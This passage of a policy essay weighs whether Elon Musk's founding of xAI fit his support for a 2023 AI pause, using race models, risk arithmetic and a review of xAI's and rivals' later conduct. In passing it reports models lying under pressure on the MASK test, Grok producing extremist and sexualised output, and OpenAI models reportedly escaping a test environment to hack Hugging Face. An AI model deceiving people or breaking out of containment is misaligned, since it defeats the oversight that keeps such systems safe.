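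A view between the two, called securitism, counts a later act as a real option only if the agent can make sure of it now. On this view, a founder who doubts his future resolve can make a careful laboratory a real option by binding himself at the start, with a written rule that the company will stop when its rivals do and outside directors who have the power to enforce it. xAI's launch announcement contained no such rule.

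### Adding a team to the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking fewer precautions improves a team's chances. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

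Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). The result is

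risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. Otherwise every team chooses total safety and the risk is zero. A larger n means a higher risk. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win and so bears less of the cost of its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for cases where the teams know more. Here are the results for three and four teams when enmity is 0.5:

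| What each team knows | μ | Risk with three teams | Risk with four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 63% | 68% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 53% | 61% |
| Only its own capability | 5 | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The last row is the exception. When capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own strength, only weak teams take risks, and an extra team makes a weak one less likely to win. The other rows fit 2023 better, because each developer knew a good deal about the rest from published test scores and outside estimates of their compute. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to change the number of teams was to encourage them to merge.

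Gan gets a similar result from quite different assumptions. The risk is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. With four, the laboratories already put all the computing power the model allows into capability research.

Neither model directly tests Musk's claim that xAI would be different, because the teams in them differ only in capability. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest how much difference xAI would have to make. In the top row of the table, adding a fourth team leaves the risk at 33 per cent only if enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.375 for every team, so a newcomer would need to make the whole field less hostile. Musk was an unlikely person to do that. Altman told Farrow that Musk badly wanted humanity to be saved, but only if he could be the one to save it. In the model, that is an enmity close to 1. Altman was a rival with a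 grudge of his own, but Musk's long quarrel with OpenAI gives the remark some support.

### The right kind of developer

Musk called his company a "third option", after Google and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership. Farrow quotes him saying that it was "starting very late in the game" and that it "hopefully does more good than harm". That is a modest claim, and by saying "hopefully" he concedes that it might do harm.

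He and his colleagues gave two quite different reasons why a third option would help, one of which concerned power. Kyle Kosic, who had left OpenAI for xAI, said at the launch discussion that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities", as McBride and Metz reported. If the main danger is that one or two companies will dominate everybody else, another competitor helps, and the race models don't count against it, because they deal with accidents caused by haste. Someone who fears both domination and accidents has to decide which is worse.

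Even as a remedy for monopoly, xAI added less than the phrase "third option" suggests. Anthropic and Inflection were already training large models, and Meta had released its own for others to use. A fifth or sixth competitor does less to break up a monopoly than a second or third. xAI also hired most of its first staff from Google and DeepMind, so it added few researchers to the field. Its entry therefore probably accelerated AI development less than it seemed to, at least until it bought enough chips to make a difference.

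The other reason was Musk's theory that a curious, truth-seeking AI would be safer for people. He preferred this to programming an AI with a moral code, which would raise the question of whose morality to use. He also feared that a model trained to be good might become the opposite.

Alexander published his reply three days after the launch discussion. He liked the spirit of the plan and thought it might only be a first draft, but he argued that it wouldn't work and would be bad if it did. He pointed out that scientists are curious about fruit flies and usually harm the ones they study. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness. It might learn all it wanted from a few thousand dissections and some simulations, or lose interest in people altogether.

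His argument that the plan wouldn't work is more technical. Developers shape a model by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose xAI rewarded a system for acting curious, and it explored jungles and distant moons. Its behaviour in training wouldn't show whether it had learned to value discovery or something else, such as certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easier to achieve if the solar system were empty.

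Alexander said that this problem was no worse for xAI than for other developers, but that aiming for curiosity made it harder to handle. Developers can tell an AI that follows orders to be curious and later tell it to stop, but they may have no way to stop an AI they have made curious above all. He was less worried than Musk about good training turning into its opposite. ChatGPT's makers had trained it hard not to praise Hitler, and in his experience it refused even when he tried to get it to.

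*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, later made the same point more bluntly. It argues that a superintelligence devoted to truth would kill people because it could find more truths with the resources that keep them alive and well.

These criticisms show that in July 2023 xAI had no good technical reason to call itself safer than its competitors. They don't show that it was more dangerous, since its competitors had no proven method either. The only other grounds for xAI's claim were the character of the people in charge and its safety practice, which outsiders could judge only later.

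Hoffman attacked the argument by criticizing Musk's character. He told Farrow that Musk's approach was "A.I. can only be saved if I deliver, if I build it," and added that he did not want "people with Messiah complexes" constructing AI. Although Hoffman was building a competing product, he identified a real weakness in the bet. Almost anyone who founds a laboratory believes that it is the right kind. If each founder acts on that belief, the number of competitors grows, and most of them must be wrong about being safer than the rest. A founder's confidence is therefore poor evidence that his entry will help, and he needs evidence that an outsider could check.

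Several entrepreneurs who had founded businesses with Musk suggested to Farrow that the arrival of Google and Microsoft in the field had made AI a new prize for him, as space and electric cars had been earlier.

Tegmark's explanation of why people race is closer to the bet itself. He told Albergotti that everybody was driving at full speed towards a cliff hidden in fog, because there was a lot of money just over the edge. He said many of them imagined that the technology would give them so much power that they could turn round and "use the power to stop all the others". He was talking about the industry and did not name Musk. If he was right, other people in the race shared Musk's belief that the way to make AI safe was to reach it first, and that belief was part of what kept them racing.

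### A worked example

Some made-up numbers make it easier to see how much the bet depends on each forecast. Suppose the risk of an AI disaster is 5 per cent if binding rules arrive, whether or not xAI exists, since the rules would bind it too. Without rules, the risk is 20 per cent if Musk stays out and 18 per cent if he builds xAI. In this example, he is right that his company makes an unregulated race slightly safer.

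Now suppose the chance of rules is 10 per cent if he stays out, and his entry destroys it completely. If he stays out, the total risk is

0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 20% = 18.5%

If he enters, it is 18 per cent. His entry ends any remaining chance of regulation, but that chance was so small that the world is still slightly safer.

If the chance of rules is 50 per cent and his entry cuts it to 40, the total risk is 12.5 per cent without him. With him it is

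0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 18% = 12.8%

His company is as safe as before, and his entry again lowers the chance of rules by ten points. But this time his entry makes things worse, because without it the world was much more likely to avoid the unregulated race.

In general, if p is the chance of rules without xAI and d is the amount by which entry lowers it, entry reduces the total risk only when

(1 − p) × (20% − 18%) > d × (18% − 5%)

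The left side is the benefit of a safer competitor if rules were never coming, and the right side is the harm from losing rules that would have come. With these figures, founding xAI would reduce the overall risk even if it ended any chance of rules, provided that chance was below about 13 per cent. If the chance was 50 per cent, founding xAI would reduce the overall risk only if it lowered that chance by less than eight points. Rules reduce the risk by far more than one careful company does, so even a small drop in the chance of rules can outweigh the company's benefit.

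All of this assumes xAI makes the race safer. If it instead made the race slightly more dangerous, by hurrying its rivals or cutting corners to catch up, the risk without rules would be, say, 21 per cent.

| Chance of rules without xAI | Chance with xAI | Total risk without xAI | Total risk with xAI, if it makes the race safer (18%) | Total risk with xAI, if it makes the race more dangerous (21%) |
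|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 18.5% | 18.0% | 21.0% |
| 50% | 40% | 12.5% | 12.8% | 14.6% |

Entry now raises the risk in both rows. Even if it had no effect on regulation, leaving the chance of rules at 10 per cent, the total risk would be 19.4 per cent, against 18.5 per cent without xAI. Musk could therefore be right that no pause was coming, and the bet would still fail. Founding a laboratory is consistent with wanting a joint pause, doubting that it will come and trusting oneself to build more safely than others. But if Musk is wrong to trust himself, founding one adds to the danger he was worried about.

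## Whether Musk's later conduct fits the bet

If Musk founded xAI because he wanted rules but didn't expect to get them, we would expect him to have kept asking for rules, including ones that would bind xAI. We would also expect him to have run xAI more safely than his rivals ran their laboratories, and to have been ready to stop if they stopped. The most useful evidence is conduct that required him to give something up, because someone who never cared about a pause could also praise safety when he had nothing to lose by it.

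### Pressing for rules

At first Musk did keep asking for oversight of AI. On 13 September 2023 he joined other technology executives at a closed meeting in the US Senate and told reporters that AI needed a referee. He repeated this on 1 November at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where he described an independent body that could watch the leading companies and raise the alarm. xAI unveiled Grok three days later. Neither appeal put him at much risk, since Congress was not close to creating such a referee.

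California's SB 1047 was a harder test, because it was a finished bill that the legislature was about to vote on. On 26 August 2024 Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

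SB 1047 would have applied to xAI very soon. Grok-3, which came out six months after Musk's post, was the first model over the bill's compute threshold, by Epoch AI's estimates. When he wrote the post, Musk was already running a data centre in Memphis built for about 100,000 GPUs, so he must have expected to cross the threshold. He had also just sued OpenAI for the second time and may have enjoyed backing a bill it disliked, but the bill's audits would have burdened xAI too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

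Musk's best chance to get national rules came a few months later. When Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, Musk was among his closest advisers. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI that same day. The order had required developers to tell the government about their safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Musk may have argued privately for keeping the order, but if so, he lost. He continued working for the administration until the end of May.

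xAI's own dealings with regulators have been selective. The European Union published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it and Meta signed none. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which asks developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks, bring in outside evaluators and report serious incidents. The company called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation.

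xAI has also sued two states over their AI laws. On 29 December 2025 it challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and would compel speech. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. In April xAI sued Colorado over a law requiring reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending.

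Neither law deals with the dangers that the pause letter's signatories had in mind. Someone can want governments to stop a runaway superintelligence and still oppose Colorado's discrimination law, so the lawsuits don't contradict the bet. Together with the European code, they suggest that xAI accepts rules about catastrophe and resists rules about data, copyright and bias. Either Musk's stated beliefs or commercial interest would explain that pattern. A training-data summary immediately exposes a company to copyright claims, whereas a promise to assess severe risks leaves much of the judgement to the company.

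FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Musk, Altman and Amodei were not among the signatories at its release. The ban would have had no fixed end, so a person could sincerely support a six-month pause and still reject it, and it isn't known whether FLI asked Musk to sign. Still, he had said he signed the 2023 letter to put his view on record even though nobody would act on it, and that reason applied equally well to the 2025 statement.

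By July 2026 Musk wanted a different kind of oversight. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reports on an interview he gave to The Economist. He proposed that the leading companies hold a safety call every few weeks and give one another a week or two of early access to new models. Government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that others had flagged. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release. He wanted the scheme to begin "immediately" and said that even six months was a long delay given how fast AI was moving.

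That is a real safety proposal, and it would bind xAI as well. But it falls far short of a moratorium or independent review, because competing companies would be reviewing each other. Early access would be worth most to a company that was behind, and Musk had admitted two weeks earlier that xAI was. The proposal would have been more convincing if xAI had already joined the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that it had not. Even the forum's members, though, don't show each other unreleased models.

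The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which xAI signed on 29 September 2026, takes much the same approach. Musk attended the meeting in person, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The pact mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei, who also signed, told reporters it was "a start".

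On 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force added deadlines. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI by then, is one of six companies due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The auditors resemble those the signatories asked for in 2023 and those SB 1047 would have required, except that a company can decline them without breaking a law. All six companies took the same step at the president's invitation, so SpaceX's participation is weak evidence about Musk in particular.

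Musk's record on regulation fits the bet fairly well up to the autumn of 2024 and less well afterwards. He never publicly opposed regulation in general, but he went from supporting an enforceable law to proposing that companies supervise each other, just as xAI was becoming large enough for such a law to affect it.

### Running a safer laboratory

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI and fifteen other companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a final version within three months but did not publish one until 20 August 2025.

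The final framework covers malicious use, such as help with biological weapons, and loss of control. It has numerical limits, which many rival frameworks lack, so an outsider can at least check them. But one of the limits is very loose. To guard against loss of control, xAI measures dishonesty with MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it takes to be true. xAI requires a lying rate below 50 per cent. It reported 43 per cent for Grok 4 and, in November 2025, 49 per cent for Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode, so both passed, though the newer model lied more often. A single test of lying is also weak evidence of whether people could keep control of a much more capable system.

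xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its safety results six weeks later, on the same day as the framework. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch without documentation reckless. He works for a competitor, and he admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases. His point was that those companies "at least do something" to test a model and write up the results before people use it. xAI may have tested Grok 4 just as early, but nobody outside could tell.

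FLI also publishes an AI Safety Index, for which a panel of independent experts grades AI companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, xAI got a D, Google DeepMind a C, and Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each. The panel relied heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company could be safer than its grade suggests. But the bet requires evidence that outsiders can check, so a company can't defend itself with evidence it withholds. FLI is also unlikely to be biased against Musk, who used to fund it.

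No company on the list scored above a D for existential safety, the category closest to what worried Musk in 2023. xAI's rivals were therefore not safe in absolute terms, and a newcomer could have done better on safety without being perfect.

Grok has often failed in public. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It promised to publish its system prompts, add checks on changes to them and set up round-the-clock monitoring. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and said that an update, live for sixteen hours, had included instructions that led Grok to echo extremist posts on X. It removed those instructions. xAI released Grok 4 on 9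 July, the day after the Hitler posts.

The worst episode came at the end of that year, when X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, and on the 14th it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia had already cut off access to Grok, and regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

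These failures don't involve the loss of control that Musk says he fears, and a company could be careless about offensive output while being very careful about dangerous capabilities. But the same habits matter for both. In May and July 2025, somebody changed the instructions of a system that millions of people used, and nobody caught the effect before the public did. In the image scandal, xAI failed to foresee an obvious misuse. Its fixes came after the harm, though it usually responded within days and published its prompts more openly than most of its rivals.

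The comparison is less one-sided for 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That is much closer to what the signatories feared than anything Grok is known to have done. The difference could mean that xAI had better containment, had less capable models, or looked less hard for such behaviour. Musk's own assessment that month supports the second explanation. He conceded that he had been wrong about Anthropic and wrote that "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*).

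### The company's legal form

Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider the public good as well as shareholders' returns. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by 9 May 2024 without announcing the change. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable mission.

The change may have had little practical effect. In Nevada hardly anyone except the shareholders can enforce a benefit corporation's duties, and Musk controlled the company either way. But benefit corporation status was the only means xAI had of holding him to his early intentions, and he dropped it within about fourteen months of the founding, before the company had a model as large as GPT-4. Anthropic, one of the two rivals he criticised most, is a public benefit corporation, and the for-profit arm of the other, OpenAI, became one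 in October 2025.

xAI merged with X in March 2025, SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and SpaceX had sold shares to the public by that July. Musk still runs the combined company and could order it to stop training AI models. Giving that order would be harder than in 2023, because he would have to explain it to public shareholders who had bought shares in a company with AI at the centre of its plans.

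### Stopping if the others stop

Musk is not widely known to have promised that xAI would halt if its rivals did. But in 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories began to discuss slowing down, and his responses give some idea of how he might behave.

In the Economist interview, published on 23 July, Musk opposed a pause. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports him concluding that superintelligent AI is inevitable and that nobody can stop or slow it. АПН's *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия* (2026), a Russian account of the interview, includes his explanation of how his views had changed since the 2023 letter. He saw no way to halt the progress of AI and robots, so he decided to look on the bright side. He then came to think that even if a stop button existed, it would probably be better not to press it, because the most likely result of AI was abundance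 for everyone.

This clearly breaks with what he had said as late as December 2025, that he would slow AI down if he could. If he would not press the button to stop AI, he can no longer say that he races only because the others won't stop. But he may have meant a permanent stop, which a supporter of a temporary pause could also reject, and a translation may blur that difference.

Musk still put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, the range he gave in October 2024 for AI going bad. By his own account, he changed his mind about the button after deciding that nobody could press it. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls this kind of change an adaptive preference, like that of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Such a change can be sincere, but Musk's is poor evidence about whether a pause would be good, because he cited no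 discovery that made AI safer. It also came after SpaceX had absorbed xAI and gone public, when a halt would have cost him far more than in 2023.

A month later, Musk gave a different reason for building AI when he addressed the staff of Cursor, an AI coding tool company that SpaceX had bought. Landymore, relaying a report by The Information, writes that Musk told them AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before anyone else. Landymore finds this incoherent because, in his view, it makes no difference who builds an uncontrollable machine. His tone is hostile and the account is second-hand. Musk could have meant that a system's early training shapes what it does after people lose control of it, which would match his 2023 theory about a curious AI. Without a claim like that, the argument lacks the bet's premise that his laboratory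 would be safer, and is only a reason to build AI first.

Then, on 12 September, Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Amodei wanted developers to leave more time between major advances, rather than halt, so that they could test each model properly (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and asked other companies to do the same. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman agreed to do so that day. Musk's three-word reply did not commit xAI to any of these measures.

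Trump rejected the idea almost at once and by 14 September was calling the fears behind it a conspiracy. On 17 September the commentator Aldo Grech noted that neither Musk nor Altman had yet defended their new position. Five days is a short time, and Musk had no duty to argue with the president. But someone pressing for a slowdown would want above all to persuade the president, who could make it compulsory, and Musk was well placed to try.

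On the same day, 14 September, Musk wrote on X that Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic and that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available, according to *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. When a user asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to artificial general intelligence (AGI), he answered that Grok 5 would be AGI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports a similar forecast from November, when he expected Grok 4.8 to trail Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but thought Grok 5 could overtake it within months.

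These forecasts are consistent with his support for Amodei, though critics may see a contradiction. The fisherman, likewise, could ask for a catch limit while still fishing. But the forecasts do show that Musk gave up little by endorsing Amodei, since a slowdown would mainly have restrained the leaders, and by his own account he was still behind them.

A later proposal from OpenAI comes closer to testing whether Musk's conduct fits the bet. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called on laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If Musk replied in the following days, his reply attracted little attention. The proposal is complicated, so a week's silence would not be evidence either way. But someone who made the bet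 should welcome this kind of offer, because it would bind everybody and comes from the rival he trusts least.

Musk should publicly offer to stop when the others do if he sees the race as an assurance game, and ask for an enforceable law if he sees it as a prisoner's dilemma. He asked for such a law in 2024, but in the summer of 2026 he treated government as the last resort, and he has not prominently offered to stop if the others do. A sincere supporter of a joint pause might do only one of these things, but it is hard to see why he would do neither.

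The accord counts somewhat in Musk's favour. xAI accepted outside evaluators when the leading companies did, so he will take on at least a light burden when his rivals share it. But the accord sets no limit on speed, and he gave up no lead by signing it.

### Which evidence tells the readings apart

Evidence favours one reading over another only if it was more likely under that reading. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Musk had a 60 per cent chance of backing SB 1047 if he sincerely wanted binding rules, and a 30 per cent chance if he only wanted to trouble OpenAI. His support then doubles the odds that he was sincere. If he had a 95 per cent chance of signing the White House accord under either motive, his signature does not change the odds.

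Much of the most quoted evidence is of this second kind. Any head of an AI company might predict that his next model will beat a rival's, agree in three words with a popular proposal, or accept an audit that five competitors have also accepted. The bet can succeed only if xAI is safer, and the Grok scandals count heavily against that claim. They are much weaker evidence against Musk's sincerity, since well-meaning people also run careless companies, and a founder can honestly believe he will be more careful than he turns out to be.

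His support for SB 1047 does distinguish between the readings, and it counts in his favour. Dropping the benefit status counts against him, though less strongly, because a lawyer might have advised it for routine fundraising reasons. He never made a conditional promise to stop, which also counts against him. He had several good occasions to make one, and at least until 2024 he would have given up almost nothing by doing so.

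The stop-button remark is the best evidence in the record that Musk changed his mind, because he described a belief he used to hold and explained why he had given it up. But he seems to have given it up in 2026, so the change can't explain why he started xAI in 2023. It may help explain why he has since become less interested in laws.

More generally, Musk's later conduct can mislead us about why he signed the letter, because his incentives changed. In March 2023 he had a registered company, a few recruits and no model. By December 2026 he had public shareholders, enormous data centres and access to the president, each of which gave him reasons to race that he did not have when he signed. If he signed sincerely, he could have drifted into his present position one decision at a time, much as Professor Procrastinate accepts the review fully intending to write it. If he signed cynically, he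 could still have come to take the danger seriously after seeing what the models of 2026 could do.

Conduct from soon after the letter is therefore better evidence of Musk's motives than conduct from 2026. The two most telling acts from that period are conflicting evidence. By May 2024 xAI had dropped its legal duty to the public, but that August Musk backed a law that would have imposed a stricter one.

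## Other signatories who built or funded AI

Other signatories also worked in AI or had money in it, and any standard used to condemn Musk should produce sensible judgments when applied to them. Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy ran AI companies when they signed. Jaan Tallinn and Ian Hogarth had invested in AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, founded a new laboratory two years later.

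Four of the five signatures are well established. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, named Mostaque, Leahy and Bengio the day after the letter's release. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of an early version of the list, has Tallinn in tenth place. It has Hogarth at number 650, far below the names that FLI vouched for, so the evidence for his signature is weaker. But he was publicly arguing for the same thing as the letter within weeks, and he is not known to have denied signing it.

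### Two heads of AI companies

Mostaque's conduct was the most like Musk's. His London company, Stability AI, had become famous in 2022 for Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. On 19 April 2023, three weeks after FLI posted the letter, the company released its own language models under the name StableLM. The larger of the first two had 7 billion parameters and about 800 billion fragments of training text, so the rule of thumb gives

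6 × 7 billion × 800 billion ≈ 3.4 × 10²² FLOP

or less than 0.2 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Stability planned versions with up to 65 billion parameters. Even a model of that size, trained on the company's whole collection of 1.5 trillion fragments, would have used only about 3 per cent as much compute as GPT-4. StableLM was nowhere near the letter's limit.

When the letter came out, Mostaque said on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea and did not agree with everything in the text. Several other early signatories had similar reservations.

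By May, Stability was "racing ahead" with new products and seeking investment at a $4 billion valuation, according to *A.I. ‘controls humanity’ in the worst-case scenario* (Mollman, 2023). In a BBC interview that month, Mostaque said people shouldn't have to trust AI companies. He argued that if a company builds its models in the open, others can criticise what it does wrong.

His defence has a gap. He told the BBC that in the worst case AI would spread and control humanity, because "you could have a million of these things replicating". A company that lets anyone download a model makes it easy to copy and can't recall it. The signatories had wanted systems to "track model leaks", in the Future of Life Institute's wording, while Stability was deliberately giving its models away. This hardly mattered with models as weak as StableLM, but the argument for openness weakens as models become more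 capable.

Mostaque resigned in March 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that he gave the concentration of power in AI as his reason, but also that Coatue Management, a large investor, had called for his resignation the year before and that senior staff kept leaving. His stated reason may have been sincere even if he had little choice. By late 2024 he was starting a new venture, the Intelligent Internet, to build open AI systems for fields such as health care and education. In *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 50 per cent. The host, Nathan Labenz, said that Mostaque had little hope for regulation or a pause. Mostaque did want standards for robots and thought there should probably be some rules on synthetic speech, because a convincing voice can manipulate people.

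Mostaque, like Musk, signed without believing in the pause, kept building AI and later offered his own kind of AI as the safer option. If Musk is a hypocrite purely because his actions didn't match his words, then so is Mostaque. It is much harder to accuse Mostaque of pretence, since the list of signatories gave his position as head of Stability AI and he had aired his doubts about the pause.

Leahy went from building models to campaigning against them. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out to reproduce GPT-3 and give it away. Their largest model from his time there, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022. It had 20 billion parameters and was trained on about 470 billion tokens (fragments of text), which implies roughly 0.3 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. Leahy had defended such releases in 2021, arguing that others would build these models anyway and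 that safety researchers outside the big companies needed something to study.

In March 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a company that researched how to keep AI under human control, and was running it when he signed. Conjecture never released anything close to GPT-4. By the autumn of 2023 he was working with ControlAI, a campaign group, to persuade governments to impose a pause. He wound Conjecture down in March 2026 and became ControlAI's US director. It is less clear when or why he stopped thinking that more open models would help.

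### Two investors

Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is a harder case than either of them because he invested in a company that did reach the frontier. He also had closer ties to the letter than Musk did. He co-founded FLI, and Labenz, who interviewed him in the weeks after the letter, introduced him as someone who had helped issue it.

That interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Special*, contains his fullest account of the tension. He had invested in nearly 180 start-ups, about half a dozen of which did fundamental AI research, including DeepMind, Anthropic and Leahy's Conjecture. He said he invested in the research companies to influence what happened inside them, not for profit. He had "always had this dilemma of not wanting to directly accelerate them", so he avoided majority stakes and bought "just enough to have a voice".

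He said founders liked this because he was investing his own money and could give up a profit if they felt uneasy about a contract. That would be harder for a venture fund, which answers to its own investors.

But money speeds up a laboratory whether or not the investor has a majority. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021, when the company was a few months old and most needed the money. In the same interview he predicted that if people could not constrain large training runs, "we're just going to die", yet he owned part of a company whose business was large training runs. He seems to have recognized this tension, and told the news site Semafor that April that it was good to have a laboratory focused on safety, but that Anthropic was also a case of proliferation.

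Tallinn, like Musk, invested in DeepMind early on to keep an eye on it. Musk later founded AI laboratories, while Tallinn kept buying small stakes and gave much of his attention to philanthropy.

Tallinn, like Musk, had a financial interest in a pause. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023, so a halt at GPT-4's level would have given it time to catch up. But the company didn't endorse the letter. A spokesperson told Kahn only that it was helpful for people to debate ways of making AI safer.

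Hogarth, a British entrepreneur, had backed dozens of AI start-ups and co-wrote an annual survey of the field, the *State of AI Report*. On 13 April 2023 the Financial Times published his essay urging a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". In June the British government made him chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to study the risks of the most powerful models. As a condition of the appointment, he agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that build such models.

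The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and was later renamed the AI Security Institute. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, which takes considerable technical skill, but it doesn't compete with the companies it examines. It also can't forbid a release, so Hogarth got much less than the moratorium that the signatories had asked governments for. The public record contains little about how he weighed his investments against his fears before June 2023, so little can safely be concluded from his case beyond the fact that he sold the shares.

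### A change of mind in public

Bengio is the best example of a signatory who changed his mind. Mila, the research institute he founded in Montreal, quotes him in *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* as saying that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". He said his opinion had changed because AI had accelerated unexpectedly. He wanted international treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

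Bengio's change of mind meets all four conditions, most of which Musk's supposed change of mind did not. Bengio had held a different view, learned something new, revised his view before acting on it, and admitted the change, so the conditions can be met. Meeting them was easier for him than it would have been for Musk, because signing a warning after becoming more worried looks consistent, while a founder who becomes less worried just as his company needs money invites suspicion.

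The exact day Bengio signed is uncertain. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* puts it on 29 March, but FLI had consulted him on the draft and had been collecting names before then. Mila probably gave the date the letter made the news. Reports of when other people signed, including Musk, deserve the same caution.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn and FLI. Its main project is non-agentic AI, which answers questions and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. LawZero hopes to use such a system as a guard on AI agents. The guard would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* describes the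 aim as building guardrails for agentic systems.

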